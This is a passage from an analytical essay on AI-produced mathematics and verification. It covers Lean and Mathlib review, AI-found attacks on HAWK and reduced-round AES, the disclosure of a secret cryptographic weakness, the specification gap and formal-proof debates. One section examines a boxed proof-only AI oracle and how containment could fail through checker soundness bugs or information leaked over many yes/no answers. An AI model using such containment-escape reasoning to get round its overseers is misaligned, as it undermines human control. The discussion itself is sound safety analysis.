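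There are also signs that AI proofs can become easier to read. In *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) rewrote AI-written Lean proofs of competition problems by hand. One problem asks for the whole numbers x and y that satisfy y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. Macbeth's version first shows that y² is at most 517, so y must lie between −22 and 22, and then has the computer check each case. Much of the text in the AI versions was irrelevant. Macbeth points out that developers had rewarded these systems only for valid proofs, not for short or clear ones. Those systems are now old, but the diagnosis suggests that rewarding clarity as well could make AI proofs easier to read.

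Records of an AI system's search may also be worth reading. In a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), Tao wrote that machine proofs can lack the insight people gain while working toward a proof. Another participant suggested extracting such insight from the record of an AI system's failed attempts. Tao agreed that such records had been valuable in his own work with an AI tool, and "in some ways more interesting than the final results."

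So far, the evidence from Navier–Stokes favors the view that understanding comes later, at least for a famous problem. Experts started explaining the proof within weeks, with some help from AI. It is much less clear that anyone will do the same for ordinary results. If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release took one specialist a month to explain, all of them would take 31 person-years. Much of that work would earn the specialists little credit, which is the problem Collas and Bessis describe. AI systems could write the explanations instead, but people would still have to read them to understand the results.

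### Merging proofs into a shared library

The closest mathematical counterpart to merging code is adding a proof to Mathlib, Lean's main library. The steps are much the same as at the online shop, except that a maintainer must approve every change.

The computer can rule out gaps in a proof's logic, which no test could do for the shop's retry code. Everything in Mathlib's main version must compile without errors and without `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof, so reviewers don't have to hunt for gaps. According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, they judge whether the material belongs in the library, is general enough and fits with what is already there, and whether others will be able to maintain it.

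Suppose a contributor defines the distance between two points in a plane and proves 100 theorems about it. The theorems are all true, but a mathematician who needs the same facts in three dimensions has to prove them again, and soon the library contains two sets of theorems that don't work together. A reviewer would ask for one definition that covers any number of dimensions. Under the guide, contributors can label small changes "easy" so that reviewers approve them quickly. Because so much depends on definitions, a change that adds or alters one generally doesn't qualify, however short it is.

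On Lean Zulip, the Mathlib contributor Joseph Myers explained that people who build part of the library also develop a shared understanding of why they set it up that way and what didn't work. He noted that an AI system might produce 1,000 proofs from an awkward definition, and even tidy each one, without ever complaining that the definition made them all harder. A human author would probably have complained by the tenth proof and fixed the definition.

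Mathlib allows AI use, but contributors must state which tools they used and how, be able to vouch for all the code they submit, and understand everything an AI system wrote. According to Mathlib's guide, a contribution its author doesn't understand may have "negative value", because the author is leaving the real work to others. The guide also states that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell well short of Mathlib's standards. That judgment predates the models that settled Navier–Stokes, so the gap may have narrowed. The shortage of reviewers was already serious in September 2025, when just under 2,000 pull requests were open.

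Kim Morrison, whose conversion of the zlib library was discussed earlier, and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library called "merely true" for AI-written mathematics. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, reproduces the plan. Any contribution from an approved account would merge automatically, without human review, if it compiled without `sorry` or new axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof). Whenever a change to Lean broke files, the library would delete them and leave AI agents to repair and restore them. thequantummilkman supports the absence of human review because it would take time away from Mathlib, but would rather mark broken proofs with `sorry` than delete them.

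This is a standing decision, like the shop's rule for merging any change that passes its tests. No one could run payment software on the "merely true" plan, because customers would be unable to pay whenever an update deleted the wrong file. A library of theorems can tolerate it because a deleted proof hurts only the people and files that rely on it, and those people can keep an old copy. The comparison suggests that the effects of an output depend on more than the arrangements around it. Even if both places merge automatically, the shop then runs the code on customers' cards, while the theorem has no effect until someone chooses to use it.

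An unreviewed proof can still do some harm. If it gets into a library that people use, it can slow down every later build, duplicate existing work, or lead others to adopt a poor definition that is hard to replace. A misleading name can cause someone to rely on a weaker statement than they intended. The most direct danger is that a Lean file can run code while the computer checks it, so a malicious contribution could attack the library's servers or the computers of people who download it. Requiring contributors to have identifiable accounts, as "merely true" would, discourages such attacks but doesn't prevent them.

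### What happens when nobody uses a proof

Premise 2 holds up well for Navier–Stokes. It took experts weeks or months to explain the proof, and no aircraft, pipe or forecast was less safe in the meantime. If someone had found a fatal error in the second week, Lei and Ren would have lost a great deal of time, but no engineer would have had to recall anything. If the proof had gone unread, the main loss would have been several million dollars' worth of computing and whatever the ideas might have led to.

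Leaving a proof unread could sometimes be harmful. Suppose an AI system proves that a common method for calculating the load on a bridge underestimates it for one type of arch. The theorem sits unread in an archive while engineers continue to use the method. The method endangers the bridges, but someone could have fixed it if they had known about the theorem. Ignoring a theorem in pure mathematics is usually harmless only because most such theorems don't reveal a problem with anything people are currently doing.

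Some uses of a proof are also easier to refuse than others. Mathlib's maintainers can turn down a contribution, a journal can reject a paper, and an engineer can stick with the old method. But no one can stop a mathematician from hearing that someone else has solved a problem, and acting on that news doesn't require reading the proof. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's announcement had forced the release of results that Buckmaster still considered badly written.

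## Mathematics with immediate practical stakes: codebreaking and algorithms

When a customer types a card number into the online shop, the browser encrypts the number before sending it. The encryption is safe only if nobody has a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on the difficulty of finding the two large primes that multiply to give a particular number. Nobody has proved that no fast way to do this exists. Cryptographers trust RSA because many skilled people have tried for decades to break it and failed.

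Codebreaking is the strongest counterexample to the idea that mathematics is inert. An engineer can ignore a new theorem about fluids, but a shop can't protect itself from a new way to break its encryption by ignoring it. An attacker still has to learn the method and turn it into a program before it has any effect, but the attacker is not the one harmed, and one attacker is enough. The computers and the encrypted data already exist, so attackers don't have to wait for anyone to build them.

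### The attacks Anthropic published in July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found with little human help. Each cost about $100,000 in computing.

One attack targeted HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Signatures let a browser confirm that it has reached the real website. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break most of today's schemes. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, working with a researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

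Cryptographers express the cost of an attack as a number of computing steps, usually a power of two. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the estimated cost fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. *Beyond LWE* (2026) gives estimates for the larger versions:

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million |
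| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 8 × 10³¹ |

*Beyond LWE* also reports recovering a HAWK-256 key in hours on a single server. If that took five hours, the same server would have needed about 38,000 years by the earlier estimate. Recovering a HAWK-512 key would still take the server more than 600 quadrillion years, even though the attack on HAWK-512 improved by a larger factor.

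The larger versions therefore remained out of reach, but HAWK had lost much of its safety margin. Anthropic estimated that HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore that margin, which would remove many of the scheme's advantages over its rivals. The designers had known about the attack since June. They withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

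The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for data sent between parties who share a key. The version that Claude studied scrambles data in 10 rounds, and the attack works only if three of them are removed. Cryptographers study such weakened versions to judge how much safety margin the full cipher has. Claude's attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of the same type, but it is still far from practical because it builds on work that requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take about 1.3 quadrillion years.

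Neither result affected a system in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and nobody protects data with seven-round AES.

### Checking an attack by running it

The HAWK attack is easy to check. A researcher can create a key, give the attack program only the public part, and see whether it returns the secret part. If it does so repeatedly, the attack works, even if the researcher can't follow the mathematics behind it. The test does not confirm the estimates for the larger versions of HAWK, and those estimates still depend on calculation.

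Nobody can run the AES attack, so someone has to check it by reading the argument. Claude found the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the claim and write the paper. Specialists would presumably have been faster, but there are few of them, and Anthropic expects the human work of studying and validating results to become the bottleneck in this field too.

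In later work at Anthropic, Claude found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices. The attack runs on an ordinary desktop computer. Anthropic is much more confident in this result than in the AES one because its researchers could choose a random key and watch the attack recover it.

This makes the most dangerous attacks the easiest to trust. Experts needed weeks to get anything useful out of the Navier–Stokes proof, which also gave people time to find mistakes. A thief with a working attack on the shop's encryption could confirm that it worked by stealing one card number, without understanding the attack or asking anyone to referee it.

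### A discovery that almost nobody has seen

The HAWK and AES attacks were public within months. In December 2026, a more serious discovery changed how companies, governments and investors acted, even though its details remained secret.

On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. But the agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to remove several widely used methods but did not state that anyone had broken them.

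Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

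The people who acted on the discovery knew very different amounts about it. The two companies knew the most, and they moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Google had set itself a deadline of 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A company has little reason to pay for such a rushed change unless it takes the danger seriously, so the new date is evidence that the two companies do, although they may also want to set an example.

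Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calls the discovery new and valid but says he does not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. The NCSC and the two AI companies agreed that the discovery was real but chose dates more than three years apart.

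The internet company Cloudflare also received a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the matter urgent and added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Investors had only the public warnings to go on, and many sold Bitcoin. Bitcoin owners authorize payments with digital signatures, so anyone who could forge the signatures could spend other people's coins. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports a low of $50,926 on December 3. James Butterfill, of the investment firm CoinShares, attributed a significant part of that day's selling to the NSA's call. By December 5 the price was below $41,000, about half its level on November 4, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

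The discovery can't explain Bitcoin's whole fall, because more than half of the decline came before the NSA's warning. Half of the November 4 price was about $41,000, so Bitcoin had stood near $82,000 a month earlier. The 13% drop to about $51,000 implies that the price had already fallen to roughly $58,000 before the warning.

Bitcoin is also unusually hard to repair. Whitehouse expects people who use reputable online services and automatic updates to get the new encryption without doing anything. They have agreed in advance to accept whatever their suppliers send, which protects them in this case. Bitcoin can't be updated this way because its users have to agree on the change. The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 Bitcoin price forecast to $100,000, warning that the need for agreement could slow the upgrade.

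The December discovery had these effects through uptake, mostly by changing people's beliefs. The mathematical weakness had existed all along without affecting prices or deadlines. Once a few informed people knew about it, others acted because they trusted those people, or sometimes only because they had seen the price fall. Most of them could not check the mathematics.

### Disclosure as the human check

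The last human check on a codebreaking method comes when its discoverers decide whom to tell. After that, anyone who knows the method can use it or pass it on, and nobody can withdraw it the way CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes.

Researchers can disclose a result gradually, much as companies release software in stages, but they can't take back what they have already disclosed if something goes wrong. Anthropic showed the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies before publishing in July.

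A warning about a weakness gives attackers information even when it leaves out the method. The technology journalist Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took the NSA's guidance as a sign that some elliptic-curve methods used by many websites may be broken. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. However, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break the common 2,048-bit form of RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Whoever is right, attackers now know that a weakness exists and that AI can find it. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes began with a rumor that turned out to be false, so a confirmed discovery could easily start other searches.

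The main argument for secrecy is that it gives defenders time. According to the NSA, adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. New encryption protects only messages sent after the change, so every month of delay adds to the material a future attacker could read. Publishing the method now would expose previously recorded messages and any systems that had not yet switched to new encryption.

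Secrecy probably can't last, though. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, and both acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. If finding such an attack costs about as much as finding the one on HAWK, many governments and some criminal groups can afford to try. The companies also argue that finding weaknesses early is good practice, because people come to trust a method when repeated attempts to break it fail.

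But outsiders can't learn from an attempt that nobody describes to them. The shop's managers don't know whether the warning concerns their website's encryption, and outside cryptographers can't look for a cheaper remedy or notice if the discoverers have overstated the danger. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. He was writing before the companies' joint statement, when even specialists had little information.

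Withholding the method seems reasonable as long as many systems are still vulnerable and being replaced. If replacement stalled, secrecy would protect fewer people each year, because the chance that someone else had found the method would keep rising.

### When a faster method makes no practical difference

Matrix multiplication is also important to almost everyone who uses a computer, but a breakthrough in it has had much less effect. A matrix is a table of numbers, and most of the computing time in AI models goes to multiplying matrices. The usual way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, because the result has n² entries and each takes n multiplications.

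In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply his method to larger matrices by repeatedly cutting them into quarters. This saves one multiplication in eight at every level and reduces the total for n × n matrices from n^3 to about n^2.81. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Decades of later work have shown that it is at most about 2.37, and many researchers expect it to be 2.

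Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that AI-written proofs OpenAI released in October and November 2026 showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The October work contained a faster method with this exponent, and the November paper proved that no method can have a lower one.

For n = 10,000, the usual method takes n³ = 10¹² steps. A method that took exactly n^(9/4) steps would need only 10⁹, a thousand times fewer. But the exponent only describes how the work grows. The real number of steps is closer to C × n^(9/4), where C is a constant that depends on the method. At n = 10,000, the new method beats the usual one only if C is below 1,000. If Strassen's method has a constant of 1, the new method beats it only if C is below about 170.

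If C were a million, the new method would start to beat the usual one at n = 100 million. A matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries and would fill about 80,000 one-terabyte disks. The earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them for real calculations. The theorem about the exponent doesn't give a practical value of C for the new method, and the record of those earlier methods is a reason to doubt that the new one will speed up any computer soon.

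The proof has already had some use, since researchers who hoped to reach an exponent of 2 can stop trying. If someone found a practical version, they would have to write it as a program and get it into the standard libraries that other software calls. It could then run in millions of programs whose owners had never heard of the theorem. Until then, the proof doesn't change how people multiply matrices and puts no one in danger.

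Some codebreaking results are equally far from practice. On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie several post-quantum methods. These methods include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the NIST standards that US agencies want people to adopt. The main result is an attack for quantum computers. The computation it requires grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as one part of the scheme gets larger. The attack is unrelated to the secret weaknesses. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post, reports that the papers came with a Lean formalization.

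Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which is made up of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards.

A simplified version of the formula shows how an attack that is fast in theory can still take a huge number of steps. Suppose the attack takes n^(c × log₂ n) steps, where n is the size of each component and c is a constant. The standards use n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so the attack takes 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), steps. If c were 1, that would be 2⁶⁴ steps. If c were 16, it would be 2¹⁰²⁴. Both attacks have the same kind of growth, so a proof that establishes only the growth doesn't determine c. The growth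 also matters less in practice because the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA increase security by adding components and keep n at 256.

Nobody will ever run the attack in its present form. CIRG expects researchers to improve it but does not know whether they can make it practical. In response, CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, using the highest security level an application can support, and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace one method with another.

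### An AI that can output only proofs

Most proofs have no practical effect until someone uses them, so it might seem safe to run a very powerful AI system that could only prove theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, considered such a system on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He called it a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, after the standard axioms of mathematics. People would seal the AI off from the outside world and give it a precise statement to prove. A simple checker would reject anything but a valid proof. In a stricter version, the checker would also discard the proof and report only that the statement had been proved.

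This would block many dangers. The AI couldn't delete a database, send an email or talk anyone into letting it out. But the protection depends on the checker, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. The checker would also have to reject files that run commands while it reads them, as ordinary Lean files can.

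Even with a perfect checker, the full proofs could be dangerous. A constructive proof that large numbers can be factored quickly would contain the method, and anyone who read it could turn it into a program.

Throwing the proofs away doesn't solve the problem either, because people can extract a secret from yes-or-no answers. Take the number 91, which is 7 × 13. Its smaller prime factor can't be more than 9, since 10 × 10 is already 100. Someone who wants to find it could ask for proofs of these statements:

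- 91 has a factor from 2 to 5. (No.)
- 91 has a factor from 6 to 7. (Yes.)
- 91 is divisible by 6. (No.)

The factor must be 7. A "no" might only mean that the AI failed to find a proof, so the questioner can also ask it to prove the opposite statement. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so about 1,024 answers would be enough to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number, which is the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each. The questioner could then read messages encrypted with that RSA key, even though the AI had proved only true, unremarkable statements about whole numbers.

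Yudkowsky doubted that the oracle would be useful, because it isn't obvious which important problems people could solve by learning that certain theorems have proofs, and a system that is safe only because nobody can do much with it is not very helpful. The RSA example suggests that he underestimated the oracle, since a long series of yes-or-no answers can reveal any fact that people can state precisely and the AI can prove. The online shop could ask whether its retry code ever charges a customer twice for one order, if somebody had first defined exactly what counts as one order. Before entering the competition, HAWK's designers could have asked whether there was an attack that required less computation than some limit.

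Both the benefit and the harm depend on who asks the questions and who hears the answers. In December, officials said that a valid weakness existed but kept the mathematics within a small circle, so the public received something close to the strictest oracle's output. That answer alone led some companies to hurry and some investors to sell, and it gave any attacker who heard it a reason to start looking for the weakness.

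## What correctness settles, and what it leaves open

Nobody can prove that the online shop's retry code never bills a customer twice until somebody defines what counts as one order. Given a definition and a proof, a computer can check every step. But that check doesn't establish whether the definition suits the shop's business, or whether the shop should be running the code at all.

### Correct or incorrect, used or unused

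A program or proof may be correct or incorrect, and people may use it or leave it alone. Each combination has a real example:

| | Used | Hardly used |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Cedar, Amazon's access-control program | The Lean version of zlib |
| Incorrect | OpenSSL while it contained Heartbleed | Meta's library of translated textbooks |

Cedar decides whether a user may do something, such as open a file, under rules that Amazon's customers write. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* reports that Amazon verified Cedar in Lean and uses it in production. The same essay describes Heartbleed, a bug one person introduced into the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The bug went unnoticed through two years of code review, exposed the private communications of millions of users and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to repair. Claude's Lean version of zlib comes with a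 proof, but everyday systems still run the C version.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) recounts how Lean users quickly refuted the claim. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find one of these formalizations without a fatal error. Lean's kernel had accepted the proofs, but they proved something other than what the book stated.

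Cedar and OpenSSL have affected a great many people, and the other two have affected hardly anyone outside the Lean community. Correctness can't explain the difference, because each pair contains one correct item and one incorrect one. It helps explain whether people got what they wanted, but only partly. OpenSSL kept encrypting traffic throughout the two years it contained the bug, and if a hospital writes a rule that lets every employee read every patient's record, Cedar will apply it exactly.

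Correctness also influences use, but errors deter people only after someone finds them. Nobody seems to have built on Meta's library, and one likely reason is that experts found the errors so soon.

### What a sorting program has to do

"Specification gap" is programmers' term for the difference between what people want and what they have written down. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) has a section on it. Even a very simple program can show it.

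Suppose the shop wants to sort a list of prices from lowest to highest. An obvious specification is that the output must be in order, so that no price is larger than any price after it. Here is a Lean program with a proof that it meets this specification:

```lean
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
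```

The program ignores the prices and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts the proof.

The specification must therefore also require the output to contain the same items as the input. "The same items" needs some care. If the input is 30, 10, 30 and the program returns 10, 30, every price in the input appears in the output, but one of the 30s has gone. The specification has to require each price to appear exactly as many times as before. In Lean, the full version for a program called `sort` is:

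```lean
(sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", and `Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. For any list of prices, only one output meets both conditions.

The specification still leaves out a good deal, including how long the program may take. A program that tried every possible arrangement until it found one in the right order would be correct. But a list of 20 different prices has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion a second the program could take up to 77 years. The specification also doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the running time. That hardly matters for prices, but in encryption software the running time can reveal a secret key.

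A proof of correctness also doesn't establish whether anyone should run the program. Suppose a hospital uses it to rank waiting patients by treatment cost and treats the cheapest first. The program is correct, but no theorem about lists can show whether this is a decent way to run a hospital. De Moura makes a similar point about medical devices and voting systems, whose specifications involve values as well as logic. He thinks publishing a formal specification at least lets people see the choice and argue about it.

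De Moura suggests making specifications easier to write by using a slow program that is obviously right as the specification for a fast one. To sort prices, the slow program could repeatedly take out the smallest price that remains. An AI system would then write a faster program and prove that the two always give the same result.

AI can write specifications too. ScienceToStartup summarizes an evaluation in which Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, while the problem set's automatic scoring accepted 81.3%. Someone who knows what each problem was meant to require has to judge the cases where the two differ. That is feasible for exercises with a written description, but the shop may never have written down what should happen when the bank's reply gets lost.

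In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided software work into working out the concepts and representing them in code. He pointed out that eliminating the coding would bring a tenfold improvement only if it took up more than nine tenths of the effort. If deciding what the software should do takes a quarter of the effort, the whole job would get at most four times faster even if writing the code and proofs took no effort.

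Formal methods can still be useful without a full specification. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalize one of the company's software tools and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but say that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. Their company sells verification work, so it gains if customers think they need experts, but the sorting program supports their point.

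### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs about programs would never have the role in software that proofs have in mathematics. Hardly any published proof is formal, so formal validity can't be what persuades mathematicians. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others have read the proof, looked for mistakes, simplified it and used it in their own work. A proof that a program is correct, by contrast, is a long series of tedious checks on one program. Nobody wants to read it or explain it to a colleague, so it never goes through the process that makes a theorem believable.

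De Millo and colleagues had three further objections:

- Proofs about small textbook algorithms don't add up to a proof about a large system.
- Real programs change all the time, and each change may invalidate the proof.
- The specification of a real system is so complicated that it may contain as many mistakes as the program.

DeMillo and colleagues had been blunter in an earlier version, which said that verification "is bound to fail in its primary purpose". Some practitioners were delighted. Pomerantz, in *Letter to the Editor*, thanked the journal for the first article he had enjoyed since 1973, and said it explained why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Many specialists were less pleased. Donaldson (2010) reports that the journal's editor-in-chief, Moshe Vardi, thought the paper looked misguided after 30 years. Lipton (2019) took the title *a polemical overreach*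 from a complaint that the DeMillo paper didn't belong in a collection of classics.

The authors clearly underestimated what was possible. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, cites two systems that researchers have verified, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the realistic C compiler CompCert. But Recto thinks the authors were right to doubt that success with toy programs would carry over to real systems. Their forecast about everyday practice held up well for decades, since few companies could devote 20 person-years to a proof.

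AI has removed much of that effort, which weakens the objection about change. If a new version of the program breaks the proof, an agent can try to repair the proof overnight. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) adds that AI increases the need for proofs, because people understand less of the code that agents write.

A simpler answer to the objection about reading is that the checker goes through every line. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. According to Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, runs to 17 million lines, and experts have certified it as correct although nobody yet understands how it works.

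Mathematicians still rely on one another. They would accept an unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis because many people have examined Lean's kernel and the definitions in Mathlib, and because the statement itself is short and has been familiar for over a century. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described still takes place, but it now concerns a small amount of shared material instead of each proof. Most software has nothing comparable. The shop would have its own specification, which perhaps three people would ever read. The objection about specifications has therefore held up best of those made in 1979.

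DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who co-wrote the original argument, apply it to AI-written mathematics in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They call OpenAI's release of 722 papers "industrial pollution" and argue that posting a result is not the same as submitting it to the community that vets and absorbs new mathematics. They fear that so many unread manuscripts will use up the attention mathematicians need to find the good ones. This worry is serious for anyone who wants to learn from the papers, but much less so for an engineer who only needs to know that a program won't crash.

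DeMillo and Lipton also begin with a question from the philosopher Imre Lakatos: "How do we know that proof checking is always accurate?" Nobody knows for certain that it is, and Lean has had a soundness bug. But Lean's kernel is small enough for people to study, and independent versions can catch its mistakes.

### A checked theorem beside an unchecked argument

The kernel's acceptance of OpenAI's Lean proof shows that the Navier–Stokes theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues explain why it doesn't also show that the company's written proof is right.

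Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT this claim with a faulty proof and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x is at least −1, so the claim is true. ChatGPT used the correct factorization in its Lean version, and Lean accepted the proof even though the written argument was wrong.

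Something similar can happen whenever developers judge an AI system only by whether Lean accepts its output. If the written argument has a mistake that makes it impossible to translate into Lean, the system can succeed only by finding another argument.

In the Navier–Stokes work, Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the written proof and the Lean proof differ. One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, which bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. The two versions compute different infinite sums over a flat grid of points. In the written proof, the term for a point at distance r from the center shrinks like 1/r³, and in Lean it shrinks like 1/r⁴. The number of points at distance r grows only in proportion to r, so both sums are finite and this step of the written proof looks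 sound. The functions in question have derivatives of every order, so needing one more probably doesn't affect the main theorem. But a mathematician who used the sharper estimate in other work couldn't cite the Lean proof for it.

The other difference is in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same. Both proofs bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The written proof's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean proof uses a different chain of inequalities, so its bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place.

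Bastounis and colleagues say that people should referee the written proof like any other, and they don't claim that it is wrong. They also prove that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because the system would sometimes have to work out whether a definition makes sense. For instance, a text may define a number as the smallest one with some property when no number has that property. Lean's operation for finding the smallest number returns 0 in such a case, so a translation can compile even though the original text was meaningless.

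This result rules out only a translator that never fails on any text, a standard human translators can't meet either. It doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular translation. ChatGPT identified each of the two Navier–Stokes differences in a little over three minutes, although the careful manual checking took much longer.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, but the notes in its collection of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, suggest one. They describe the files as formalizations of "the results presented in" the company's papers. Read narrowly, that phrase covers the main theorems but not the argument behind them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, likewise treats whether the Lean statements match the manuscript as a separate question from whether the Lean proof passes the check.

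How much the mismatch matters depends on what people want from the proof. Those who need only the theorem can rely on Lean, but anyone who wants the method has to rely on the written version and on experts such as Lei and Ren who have worked through it.

### What no proof can establish about a machine

James Fetzer's 1988 objection was that a proof about a physical computer is only as good as the evidence for its premises. A proof derives its conclusion from premises, so proving that a real computer will display 4 when someone adds 2 and 2 requires at least one premise about that computer, such as that its processor adds correctly. Mathematicians can't prove that premise, so engineers test processors, and tests can miss a case. Fetzer accepted that a proof can be conclusive about an abstract machine, because such a machine follows its rules by definition.

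For example, a program's proof may assume that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. But on certain memory chips, a program that reads one row many times in quick succession can change bits in the neighboring rows. Attackers can use this effect, known as Rowhammer, to alter the data of another program whose proof relied on that assumption.

Paulson and Hähnle have both replied that this is no reason to give up proving things about a program's text. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also depends on tests of the steel, but the calculation is still worth doing. A formal proof also lists its premises, so engineers know what to test.

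Even if AI makes proofs easy to produce, they don't weaken Fetzer's conclusion, since they provide no new evidence about processors. But they can reduce the number of premises. A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, which is unnecessary if the proof is about the compiled program itself. Proofs of this second kind used to be far too laborious for ordinary software, because compiled programs are long and hard to follow.

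### The proofs about 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, released results of this kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

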